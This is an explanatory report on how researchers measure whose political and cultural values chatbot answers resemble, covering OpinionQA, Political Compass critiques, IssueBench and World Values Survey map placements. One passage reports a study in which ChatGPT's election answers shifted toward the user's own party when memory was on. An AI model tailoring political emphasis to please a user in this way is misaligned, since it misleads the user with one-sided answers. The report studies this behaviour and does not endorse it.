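# Whose cultural and political values language models reflect, and which users care

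## What it means for a model to reflect someone's values

A language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large amount of human writing and produces text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots run on such models. ChatGPT (OpenAI) has the most users, and others include Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (Elon Musk's AI company). People ask chatbots for recipes and computer code, but also whether a war is just, how strict a parent should be, or which party has the better housing plan. Opinions on these questions vary with country, religion, age and politics, and chatbots' answers resemble some groups' opinions more than others'.

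When researchers write that a model "reflects" a group's values, they usually mean only that its answers resemble those that members of the group would give. They can measure this resemblance without settling whether the model has values of its own.

Take a user who types a short question into a chatbot: should we keep the death penalty?

### Where the answer comes from

The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous number of documents, including web pages, books, news articles and forum posts, and split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this process across the whole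 collection.

To predict text well, a model has to learn how people write about executions, including which arguments go with which kind of writer, though nobody tells it at this stage what to think about them. If a pretrained model is given the opening of a letter to a Texas newspaper from a murder victim's brother, it may well continue with a call for execution, whereas it will probably continue a human rights group's leaflet with arguments against it. A pretrained model can therefore produce many viewpoints, and how readily it produces each one depends on who wrote its training documents and which documents the developers kept.

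A pretrained model makes a poor conversation partner because it may continue a question with more questions. Developers fix this in post-training, when they tune the model to behave as they want. They usually start by training it on sample conversations with good replies, and then use human feedback. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person following the developer's guidelines marks the better one. The developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by estimating how much the raters would like it. They then tune the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

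Suppose raters compare two drafts on the death penalty, one arguing for abolition and the other setting out both sides, and they mostly choose the second. A model tuned on their choices will tend to set out both sides, and will probably do the same on abortion and gun control, because tuning carries over to questions no rater saw. Developers also have models make some of the comparisons using written principles, which shifts influence from the raters to whoever wrote the principles.

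People shape a model's answers at several points. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a 2023 policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, lists the internet users whose writing goes into the training data, the crowd workers who give feedback, and the developers who make the high-level decisions about both.

Developers can still steer the model after training with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that they place before the user's conversation and usually keep hidden. It might tell the model to offer no opinion on contested political questions. Many chatbots can also search the web, and some draw on a memory of the user's earlier conversations. A researcher who tests the model through code, without these additions, may therefore get different answers from those that ordinary users see.

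A model's default answer is the one it gives when the user hasn't asked for a particular viewpoint. If a user types "argue for the death penalty as a prosecutor would", the reply mostly shows how well the model can imitate a prosecutor. Developers bear more responsibility for default answers than for other answers, because the user did nothing to cause a default answer's slant.

### How an answer about the death penalty carries values

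The plainest way for a model to reflect someone's values on the death penalty is to say whether to keep or abolish it. But chatbots often avoid stating positions on political questions, so looking only at stated positions misses most of what matters. A model's choice of arguments can also reflect someone's values. An answer might cover both sides, listing wrongful convictions, the cost of appeals and racial disparities in sentencing as arguments against the death penalty, but only deterrence as an argument for it. Many supporters care less about deterrence than about desert, the idea that some murderers deserve to die, and the answer would leave out their view.

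Emphasis is harder to spot. Two answers can contain the same arguments but differ in which comes first, how much space each gets, and which is qualified with a phrase like "supporters claim". Sources also matter, because an answer that takes its facts from Amnesty International will read differently from one that takes them from an association of prosecutors.

A refusal can also reflect values, even if it seems like the safe choice. If a model declines to give a view on the death penalty but condemns slavery, its training has led it to treat the first question as open and the second as settled. Many Americans would agree with that distinction. In the European Union, where member states must have abolished the death penalty, many people would consider both questions settled and find the refusal odd.

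*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary analysis from the Algorithms+Elections Project by researchers at Princeton University, provides some direct evidence on emphasis. In the last days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states sent political questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which answers had drawn on memory. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. But with memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so they attributed the shift to emphasis,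 largely by elimination.

That average shift is small, and the judges were themselves language models that may have had leanings of their own. The shift could be much larger in single cases, so two neighbours who type the same words may get different default answers. One Democrat in Michigan named protecting democracy as the main concern. The judges rated the answer 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate.

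### Having a lean, differing from people, and being wrong

Arguments about biased models often confuse three claims that need different evidence. To separate these claims, suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times, in varied wording, to choose between keeping and abolishing the death penalty, and it picks abolition 80 times.

This shows that the model has a lean, a systematic tendency towards one side. The researcher needs nothing but the model to establish it.

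The researcher also needs a survey to show that the lean differs from a population's views. In a country where 45% of adults favour abolition, the model is 35 percentage points from the public. In a country where 80% favour it, the distance is zero, although the model and its lean are the same. A model with no lean can also differ from the public. If it picked each option 50 times, it would be 30 points from the public in the second country.

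Whether the lean is wrong depends on how the model ought to answer, and a count alone cannot establish that. A person who believes chatbots should mirror their users will object to the 80 in one country and accept it in the other. Someone who believes chatbots should stay out of politics will object in both. A committed abolitionist may think 80 is too low.

Much of the public dispute comes from confusing these claims. A critic shows that a model has a lean and concludes that the developer has done something wrong. A defender replies that the model's answers are correct. They may be, but the defender has still conceded that the model has a lean and that its answers are far from the views of people who disagree.

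### Biased compared with what?

"Bias" means a departure from some reference point, which writers often leave unstated. Four reference points are common, and whether the same hypothetical model counts as biased depends on which one is used.

| Reference point | What researchers compare the answers with | Verdict on a model that picks abolition 80 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A national average | A survey of one country's adults | Biased where 45% favour abolition, unbiased where 80% do |
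| The world's population | Surveys from many countries, pooled | Depends on how the researcher weights countries |
| The midpoint of a test | The centre of a scale that the test's designers drew up | Biased towards abolition by 30 points |
| The evidence | Research on the factual parts of the question | None on the choice itself, only on factual claims in the answers |

A national average can hide how poorly a model matches particular groups, though it looks like the most natural standard of comparison. A model might match the national figure on the death penalty, for example, and still be far from the views of weekly churchgoers. The Stanford HAI brief uses OpinionQA, a set of opinion-poll questions, to compare models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. The groups whose views the models of that time matched poorly included people aged 65 and over, widowed people and regular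 attenders of religious services. American researchers have usually taken the national average to mean that of the American public, which a user in Jakarta has no particular reason to care about.

Comparing a model's values with those of the whole world removes that objection but raises another, because researchers who pool surveys have to decide whether to give Iceland as much weight as India. The result may depend on that choice. For example, most countries have ended the death penalty in law or in practice, but most of the world's people live in countries that have not, including China, India and the United States, although laws are only a rough guide to opinion.

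A midpoint, such as the zero on the Princeton researchers' scale, is convenient because it requires no survey. But someone has to decide where to put it. Support for executing murderers might fall near the centre of a scale designed in the United States and near the edge of one designed in Norway.

Research can address some questions about the death penalty, such as whether executions deter murder, how often courts convict innocent people and what a capital trial costs. Where the evidence favours one side, an accurate answer will please that side more, and a test that treats the midpoint between the two sides as neutral will score that answer as biased. But no study can show whether a murderer deserves to die, which for many people is the main question.

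### How many people ask

ChatGPT alone had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December, it had about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

The most detailed figures come from the United States, where the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, regularly surveys chatbot use. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, though Pew has since changed the wording of the question. In the 2026 survey, 24% used them every day. ChatGPT was used by 44% of adults, Gemini by 24%, Grok by 8% and Claude by 6%, so OpenAI's choices about default answers affect more Americans than any competitor's.

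Far fewer people report using chatbots for politics. In an October 2026 Pew survey, 8% of US adults, still about 20 million people, said they were using one for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

Broader questions produce higher estimates of political chatbot use. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, found that 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who sometimes do. Caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reported that in May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. The Algorithms+Elections Project puts election-related use between 8% and 40%, depending on how the surveyor asks.

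Survey estimates of news use also depend on wording. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% answered "rarely", so 35% got at least some news this way. In Pew's February survey, only 13% said they used chatbots for news. Six months of growth is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, and much of it is probably due to offering "rarely" as an answer.

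These surveys don't count a student who asks a chatbot about the death penalty for an essay, since the student isn't looking for news or election information and may not think of the question as political. The figures therefore probably understate how often people ask chatbots about values. They also leave out people who see a model's text without looking for it. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of American adults come across AI summaries at least sometimes when they search the web.

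The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that outside the United States, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% name AI as their main source. The University of Oxford says the online survey behind these figures covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Much of the growth came from southern and eastern Europe and parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Use was higher at the political extremes, at 16% among people who place themselves very far to the left and 15% among those very far to the right. People who use chatbots for news are thus increasingly spread across countries with different values, and they include many with strong political views.

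Once the reference point is clear, whose values do the answers reflect? Which users and non-users care whose values those are? Who decides what the default answer should be to a question like the one about the death penalty?

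## How a model's answers are compared with people's opinions

Most researchers who want to know whose values a model reflects start with an opinion poll. Pollsters have already chosen the topics, worded the questions and collected answers from thousands of people, so a researcher can ask a model the same questions and compare the two sets of answers. Shibani Santurkar and her colleagues built the best-known test of this kind, OpinionQA, in 2023 from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew's American polls.

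### From a poll question to a score

Suppose a poll asks about the death penalty and offers four options: A for strongly oppose, B for somewhat oppose, C for somewhat support and D for strongly support. The researcher gives the model the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", then records the model's probability for each of the four letters as the next token. The researcher ignores all other tokens and rescales the four probabilities to add up to 100%. This gives one model's spread of answers in the same form as a poll's spread across people. In the OpinionQA paper's illustration, a model told to answer as a Democrat put about 55% on the view that easy legal access to guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence, 45% on "a fair amount" and almost nothing on the other two options.

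Companies often hide these probabilities, in which case researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to write out percentages.

Suppose 40% of the population choose A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D, while the model puts 90% on A, 10% on B and nothing on C or D. OpinionQA compares the two with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn the model's distribution into the population's. Work here means the share of answers moved times the number of steps it moves, with neighbouring options one step apart. The model has 50 percentage points too many on A. Of these, 20 must move one step to B, 20 two steps to C, and 10 three steps to D. That makes 20 + 40 + 30 = 90 points of work, or a distance of 0.9.

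The largest possible distance is the number of options less one, here 3, which occurs when everyone is at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. Dividing by it puts every question on the same footing:

score = 1 − W / (N − 1) = 1 − 0.9 / 3 = 0.7

W is the distance and N is the number of options. The researcher calculates this score for each question, then averages the scores. An average of 1 means that the model's distribution of answers matches the population's on every question.

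The Wasserstein distance suits polls because it accounts for the order of the options. If a whole population strongly opposed the death penalty, a model that always answered "somewhat oppose" would score 0.67 and one that always answered "strongly support" would score 0. Several common measures of difference would give both models the same score.

The score doesn't show direction. A model that put 10% on A, 30% on B, 20% on C and 40% on D would also score 0.7 against the population above, although its answers favor the death penalty far more than the first model's do. To learn which way a model leans, the researcher has to compare its answers with those of several groups and see which group it matches best.

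### What OpinionQA found

The Stanford HAI researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. All nine are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but most later work uses the same three measures.

The first measure, representativeness, is how closely a model's default answers match those of the American public, or of any one of the 60 groups. Every group's answers were closer to the public's than any model's were. Most models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change match each other.

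Models tuned on human feedback did worse on this measure. Models that had only been pretrained came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated, high-income and less religious people. One of them, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, and it gave President Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. It reproduced the most common answer among liberals but not their disagreements.

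The second measure, steerability, is how well a model can take on a group's views when asked. The researchers told the models, in three different ways, to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups, and kept whichever worked best. Most models improved, but by a similar amount for every group, so they still matched the same groups less well than others.

The third measure, consistency, is the share of topics on which the group closest to a model is also the closest overall. Consistency was fairly low. Even the models that were liberal on most topics matched conservatives on religion.

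*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) put the same questions to newer models but had each model write out its spread of answers as percentages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 out of 100 against adults under 30 and 92.1 against those aged 65 and over, so it had almost no age gap. Its weakest match among the age and education groups was with people who hadn't finished high school, at 88.8. A much smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, still had a wide age gap, at 68.9 against 62.1. These scores aren't comparable with those of 2023. A model that writes out percentages may be recalling how Americans answer polls rather than leaning the same way itself.

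*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied OpinionQA to the reward models used in post-training. Different reward models ranked the groups in a broadly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical order). The tendency to favour some groups over others is therefore not limited to one developer's reward model.

Steering models toward particular opinions has improved but remains uneven. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models on the known opinions of individual Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters. The method generally beat the alternatives, but it did worse on centrist and right-wing profiles than on left-wing ones and predicted neutral answers poorly.

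### How the format changes the answers

All these results assume that a model's choice among lettered options reveals something about the model. *More Human than Human*, a 2023 paper by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, shows what can go wrong. It concluded that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats the vast majority of the time, an early claim that was widely reported. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reviewed the paper in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* and found several flaws.

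The researchers tested text-davinci-003, which ChatGPT didn't run on, although Narayanan and Kapoor added in a note that the tests also included a model ChatGPT used in its first months. The researchers told the model to pick one of four options without explanation. When Narayanan and Kapoor simply asked GPT-4, which did run ChatGPT, for its opinion on the same 62 statements, it declined 52 times and answered directly five times. When they made it choose an option, it answered about 80% of the time. The researchers also relied on the model to say how an average Democrat and an average Republican would answer. Another critic, Colin Fraser, found that when he reversed the order in which the prompt mentioned the two parties, the model agreed with Republicans most of the time. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the paper gave little evidence either way on whether ChatGPT was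 neutral.

The Political Compass is a popular online quiz that uses 62 statements to place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. It has no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had used the quiz on language models, ten of which forced the model to choose one of the quiz's answers. They then tested up to ten models, changing one feature of the test at a time.

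The researchers first removed the instruction to choose an answer. Without it, four of the models, three of them versions of GPT, gave no usable answer to any statement. Next they tried different ways of pressing the models to choose, including a plea that the user would otherwise lose their job. This made some models comply and others stop answering. They also reworded the opening question, for example from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view". On the quiz's chart, GPT-3.5's positions under two of the wordings were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and on 23 of the 62 statements it agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. The model stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the chart throughout, so the direction of its lean was more stable than the size.

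The last test by Röttger and colleagues matters most for ordinary users. They asked two models to write something, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed when choosing from a list and mostly disagreed when writing. No statement showed the opposite shift. The models seem to have had some tendency to say "agree" in a quiz regardless of the content, and a quiz score can't separate that tendency from a political lean.

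Psychologists guard against people's habit of agreeing with statements regardless of content by including statements that point in opposite directions. People who agree with one set tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Meyer and colleagues that found the reverse in language models. Across 56 models and 29 questionnaires, models that agreed more with one set of statements also agreed more with the opposite set, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.81, compared with −0.69 to −0.82 in people.

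### The pull of the letter A

The order and labels of the options also affect a model's answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. All the models had a bias linked to the letter A, whichever answer it labelled, and most of the apparent differences between models came from such biases. When the researchers averaged the results over every possible order of the options, pretrained models gave nearly equal weight to each answer, whatever the question. Tuned models varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the survey results than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

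A model that splits its answers evenly gets misleading scores. If it puts 25% on each of the four death penalty options, it scores 0.83 against the divided population in the worked example, higher than the model with a strong opinion. It scores only 0.58 against a more united group, in which 80% strongly oppose the death penalty, 15% somewhat oppose it and 5% somewhat support it. The model seems to reflect the first group's values better, even though it favors none of the options.

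Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that this accounts for part of what OpinionQA found. In the Pew polls, the groups whose answers are closest to an even split include people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Pretrained models seemed to match these groups best. The models seemed to match people aged 65 and over and widowed people worst, and these groups have the least evenly split answers in their categories. If they are right, the test was measuring how evenly split each group's answers are.

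This objection has limits. Many of the census questions ask for personal facts, such as a person's sex or whether they have given birth in the past year, and an even split is a reasonable response from a program with no sex or children. But the researchers found the same link between a group's score and how divided it is when they used opinion polls. The Stanford HAI team had also repeated its analysis with the options in different orders and reported that its results held. That check removes the effect of a model's preference for the letter A, but an evenly split model can still look closest to a divided group.

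A related problem affects comparisons between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed every country as close to the middle of nearly every scale. A model's answers can therefore be close to a country's only because that country is near the middle too. To address this, the paper uses a score that also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country are from the global average.

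### When a neutral option changes the finding

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested newer models from five companies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the presentation, listing the options in ascending or descending order and asking for either a number or the full text of the answer. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking of countries by how close their answers are to a model's could therefore depend on how the researcher presented the questions.

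They also tested models indirectly, by having them compare pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist against collectivist. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating shifted its preferences sharply on some cultural dimensions and hardly at all on others. Steering also did poorly. When models were told to answer as people from a given country, their answers were about six times as far from human answers as people from different countries were from one another. With an optimised prompt, they were about twice as far.

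Mazeika and colleagues had claimed that GPT-4o places different values on human lives in different countries, based on a study that made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two answer scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale with "no preference" as the midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time.

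The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that the ranking was an artefact and the model values all lives equally. Post-training may have taught GPT-4o to pick the neutral answer whenever there is one, while leaving a preference that shows only when it has to choose. Some uses of AI do force a choice, such as ranking applications for aid. The experiment shows that neither scale alone describes the model, and that researchers who report only one can reach almost opposite conclusions depending on which they choose. Khan and colleagues say their work shouldn't be taken as proof that such tests are invalid in principle.

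### A defence of questionnaires

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the Political Compass quiz can't capture open-ended reasoning, but defends it as a consistent way to compare many models, partly because other questionnaires have placed models on the same side of the political spectrum.

Newer models' answers may also depend less on how the prompt is phrased. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave seven models three political quizzes, introduced with ten different phrases adapted from the 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues. On five scales, differences between models accounted for between 90% and 98% of the variation in scores, and differences in phrasing for less than 2%.

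The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Röttger and colleagues measured the largest shift in one model's answers, whereas the 2026 study compared the effect of phrasing with the differences between seven models. When the models differ greatly, any other influence looks small by comparison. The 2026 study also kept the multiple-choice format, so it doesn't address the finding that models take different positions when they write freely.

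The Political Compass's social scale is supposed to run from libertarian to authoritarian, but it had almost no correlation with another quiz's scale for authority (0.03) and a strong one with that quiz's scale for cultural progressivism (0.72). A model's score can therefore be steady and still measure something other than what the scale's name suggests. When Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles, a model's quiz position didn't predict the errors it made.

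### Dilemmas in place of survey questions

One way to improve the questions is to make them concrete. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) rewrote items from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of moral, social and political values, as everyday dilemmas. For example, a question about how important religion is became a scenario in which a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model was asked whether it supports or opposes the plan. They wrote 600 scenarios with the help of a language model, labelled the two options A and B in random order, and measured the probability the model assigned to each letter.

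The researchers used dilemmas because models often evade direct questions. Llama refused 30% of direct questions when told in detail to answer as a person from a particular country, and 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. The dilemmas produced clearer differences between models.

It is harder to establish whether a dilemma measures the same value as the question it replaces. A devout person, for example, might like elective holidays because they would suit a minority faith. Dang and colleagues checked by giving both versions to 65 people in Vietnam, and the answers matched to a statistically significant degree for six of the ten values. Many such tests are checked less against people, but this check leaves four values in doubt and covers only one country. The three models were also small, with three or four billion parameters each, and the dilemmas still force a choice.

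### Measuring what models write

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses writing requests instead of a questionnaire. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots and removed those unrelated to politics. From the rest they drew 212 issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", keeping users' spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every issue, version and template gives almost 2.5 million prompts.

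The researchers used 1,000 of the templates in their own experiments and collected five replies to each prompt from eight models. Another language model sorted the replies on a five-point scale from "only favourable" to "only unfavourable", with a separate label for refusals. The researchers chose and checked this model using 500 replies they had labelled by hand. It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" favourable, but almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one.

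The prompts use a thousand templates with different wording, so a lean that persists across them can't depend on one phrase. At least half of GPT-4o mini's replies took the same stance on 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues. That stance was neutral on 69 of them, including the ethics of abortion, and favourable or unfavourable on the other 111. Some of these 111 stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but the replies also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided.

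The models usually wrote what users asked for. GPT-4o mini wrote mostly favourable texts on 79% of issues when asked to, and mostly unfavourable texts on 93%. But it often included a point for the other side, and the more it favoured something by default, the harder it was to get a purely critical text.

Röttger and colleagues could match 20 of the issues with votes on iSideWith, an American website where volunteers give their political opinions. They placed voters and models on a scale from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, but they could still differ widely from Democrats. On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the models were between −0.51 and −0.47.

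IssueBench comes much closer to real use than a quiz does, but it has limitations. Visitors to iSideWith are not a random sample of voters, and 20 issues may not represent American politics. The prompts are all in English and ask the model to write a text, whereas many users ask for information or advice. The models date from 2024. A model's share of critical essays is also not quite equivalent to a party's share of opponents, since a person who opposes the death penalty may still write a balanced essay about it.

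### Rankings that hold while scores move

GYROval, a benchmark that Didenko and colleagues built in 2026, keeps the two-option format but is designed to measure stability. Only three of the 14 earlier tests they reviewed reported reliability statistics. GYROval has 224 short scenarios that set sacred against secular values, or obedience against personal freedom. The scenarios cover seven themes, from family to work, and four roles: the model gives advice, acts for the user, chooses on someone's behalf or judges what someone else has done.

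The 20 models' answers varied a lot with the role they were given. They chose the secular or freedom-minded option 80% of the time when judging other people's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting for the user. Even so, the models' ranking was much more similar across roles than chance would produce, and it changed little between English and Russian among the 11 models tested in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales. Rankings in the middle were less stable, and T-Lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another.

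So a statement like "this model is more secular than that one" can be reliable even where "this model is 70% secular" isn't. The ranking still needs some caution, because the researchers never reworded the prompts, a change that had moved GPT-3.5 so far on the Political Compass. They also kept the options in a fixed order, and the secular or freedom-minded option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could classify it automatically. A model that tends to choose the second option would look more secular than it is, in every role and both languages. Because no people have answered the scenarios, GYROval also can't show whose values a model is close to.

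In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They treated each model's answers as a cloud of points rather than a single average. Individual answers varied from query to query around a stable centre. For most models, that centre was further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Of the 21 models they examined more closely, 11 had a narrower spread of answers than any national population.

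The stable centre is good evidence that the swings other researchers found are not pure noise. The narrow spread is harder to interpret, because the researchers compared variation within one model with variation between thousands of people. If one person took the same survey repeatedly, their answers would presumably also vary less than those of a whole country.

### What a survey score can support

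Survey scores are most useful for comparisons in which only the model changes. A developer can ask a model the same questions before and after post-training, in shuffled order and several wordings. If the answers move towards one group's, the post-training is the most likely cause. Two models can also be compared side by side, provided that the gap between them is larger than the shifts caused by wording and layout, so a difference of 0.02 on one fixed prompt shows very little.

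A score is a much less reliable guide to what users read. Didenko and colleagues cite one test in which models' questionnaire answers had almost no correlation (0.04) with the values expressed in their free-text replies to situations. To learn what a chatbot writes about the death penalty, a researcher has to collect its texts on the subject and judge them with another model, as for IssueBench, or with human readers.

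A higher score isn't always better, either. Suppose 45% of a country's adults want to abolish the death penalty and 55% want to keep it. A model with a perfect score would argue for abolition to 45 users in every 100 and for keeping it to the other 55, more or less at random, so each user would get a one-sided answer. A chatbot that gave all 100 users both sides might serve them better, but it couldn't be scored until someone forced it to choose one. The Stanford HAI researchers therefore presented OpinionQA as a way to find groups that models represent badly, and warned developers against using it as a target.

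## Which countries' values the answers resemble

Most researchers who compare a model with many countries at once use the Inglehart-Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel created using data from the World Values Survey and related surveys.

### The map and how a model gets a place on it

The map places each country by its people's average answers to ten questions. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, which national goals matter most, and which qualities children should learn at home.

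The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. People in countries near the bottom put more weight on religion, obedience and traditional family life. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. People in countries near the left put economic and physical security first, while those near the right put more weight on tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life. Sweden is near the top right, and Jordan is near the bottom left.

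The axes come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of answers on which people differ most. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) reports that the two axes capture 39% of the variation in individual answers. A model can therefore share a country's place on the map and still answer many questions differently from its people.

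To place a model, researchers usually tell it that it is "an average human being", ask the ten questions and allow only a number or a listed option as the answer. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. They subtract the human average from each answer and divide by the human standard deviation. If people rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 4 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, a model that answered 10 would score (10 − 4) / 3 = 2. They then multiply the ten scores by the weights from the human data and add them up, once for each axis, which gives two totals, PC1 and PC2. A final rescaling gives the map position:

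x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The researchers repeat this with several wordings of the "average human being" instruction and average the results. They measure cultural alignment, or how closely the model's answers match a country's, by the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's point.

### The early studies

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models' answers resemble those of people in Western countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions and answers from international surveys, and scored how similar a model's answers were to each country's. By default, the answers were closest to those of the United States and some European and South American countries.

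In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave language models psychological tests as well as surveys. The models' results were most like those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The resemblance fell as a population's cultural distance from those societies grew, with a correlation of −0.70.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024) placed five OpenAI models on the same map as 107 countries and territories. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan, 4.00 from Libya and 3.95 from Ghana. Every version from GPT-3 to GPT-4o leaned towards self-expression to a similar degree, but their positions on the traditional-secular axis varied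 with no trend over time.

Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes: the English prompts, the mix of training text, and the values of a development team based in the United States. They couldn't separate these causes because every model came from one company and every question was in English.

### Whether the lean persists

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including the four from Chinese companies, all fell on the self-expression side. GPT-4o scored (3.66, 0.18), close to the (3.35, 0.50) of the earlier study, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much nearer the centre at (1.28, 0.39). Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, so the side of the map a model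 falls on is a more reliable result than the country it is closest to.

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that this pattern reflects the survey method, ten questions in English, more than the training text. Their evidence is weak. They didn't test other languages, and AceGPT, the Arabic model meant to test the training explanation, refused the question about national pride and so has no position. The Chinese models' answers lean the same way as the American models' answers, but the Chinese models were probably trained on a lot of English text too.

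The lean also persists when the prompt assigns an identity other than nationality. Eren and colleagues told five models to answer as people in 234 occupations. The answers for most occupational fields stayed on the self-expression side, many of them close to Protestant Europe. Answers for accounting and cybersecurity moved up towards the countries labelled Confucian on the map, and those for religion and theology moved down towards traditional values.

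Most of these models are smaller or older than the ones people now use. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four newer ones (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. They asked each model how a population would divide among the answers to the ten questions. They used their own scale, on which the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

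When the prompts mentioned only "a population of adults" and named no country, current models' positions were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real ones. A model that always answered with the world average would have been closer, at about 0.40 units.

### Telling the model which country

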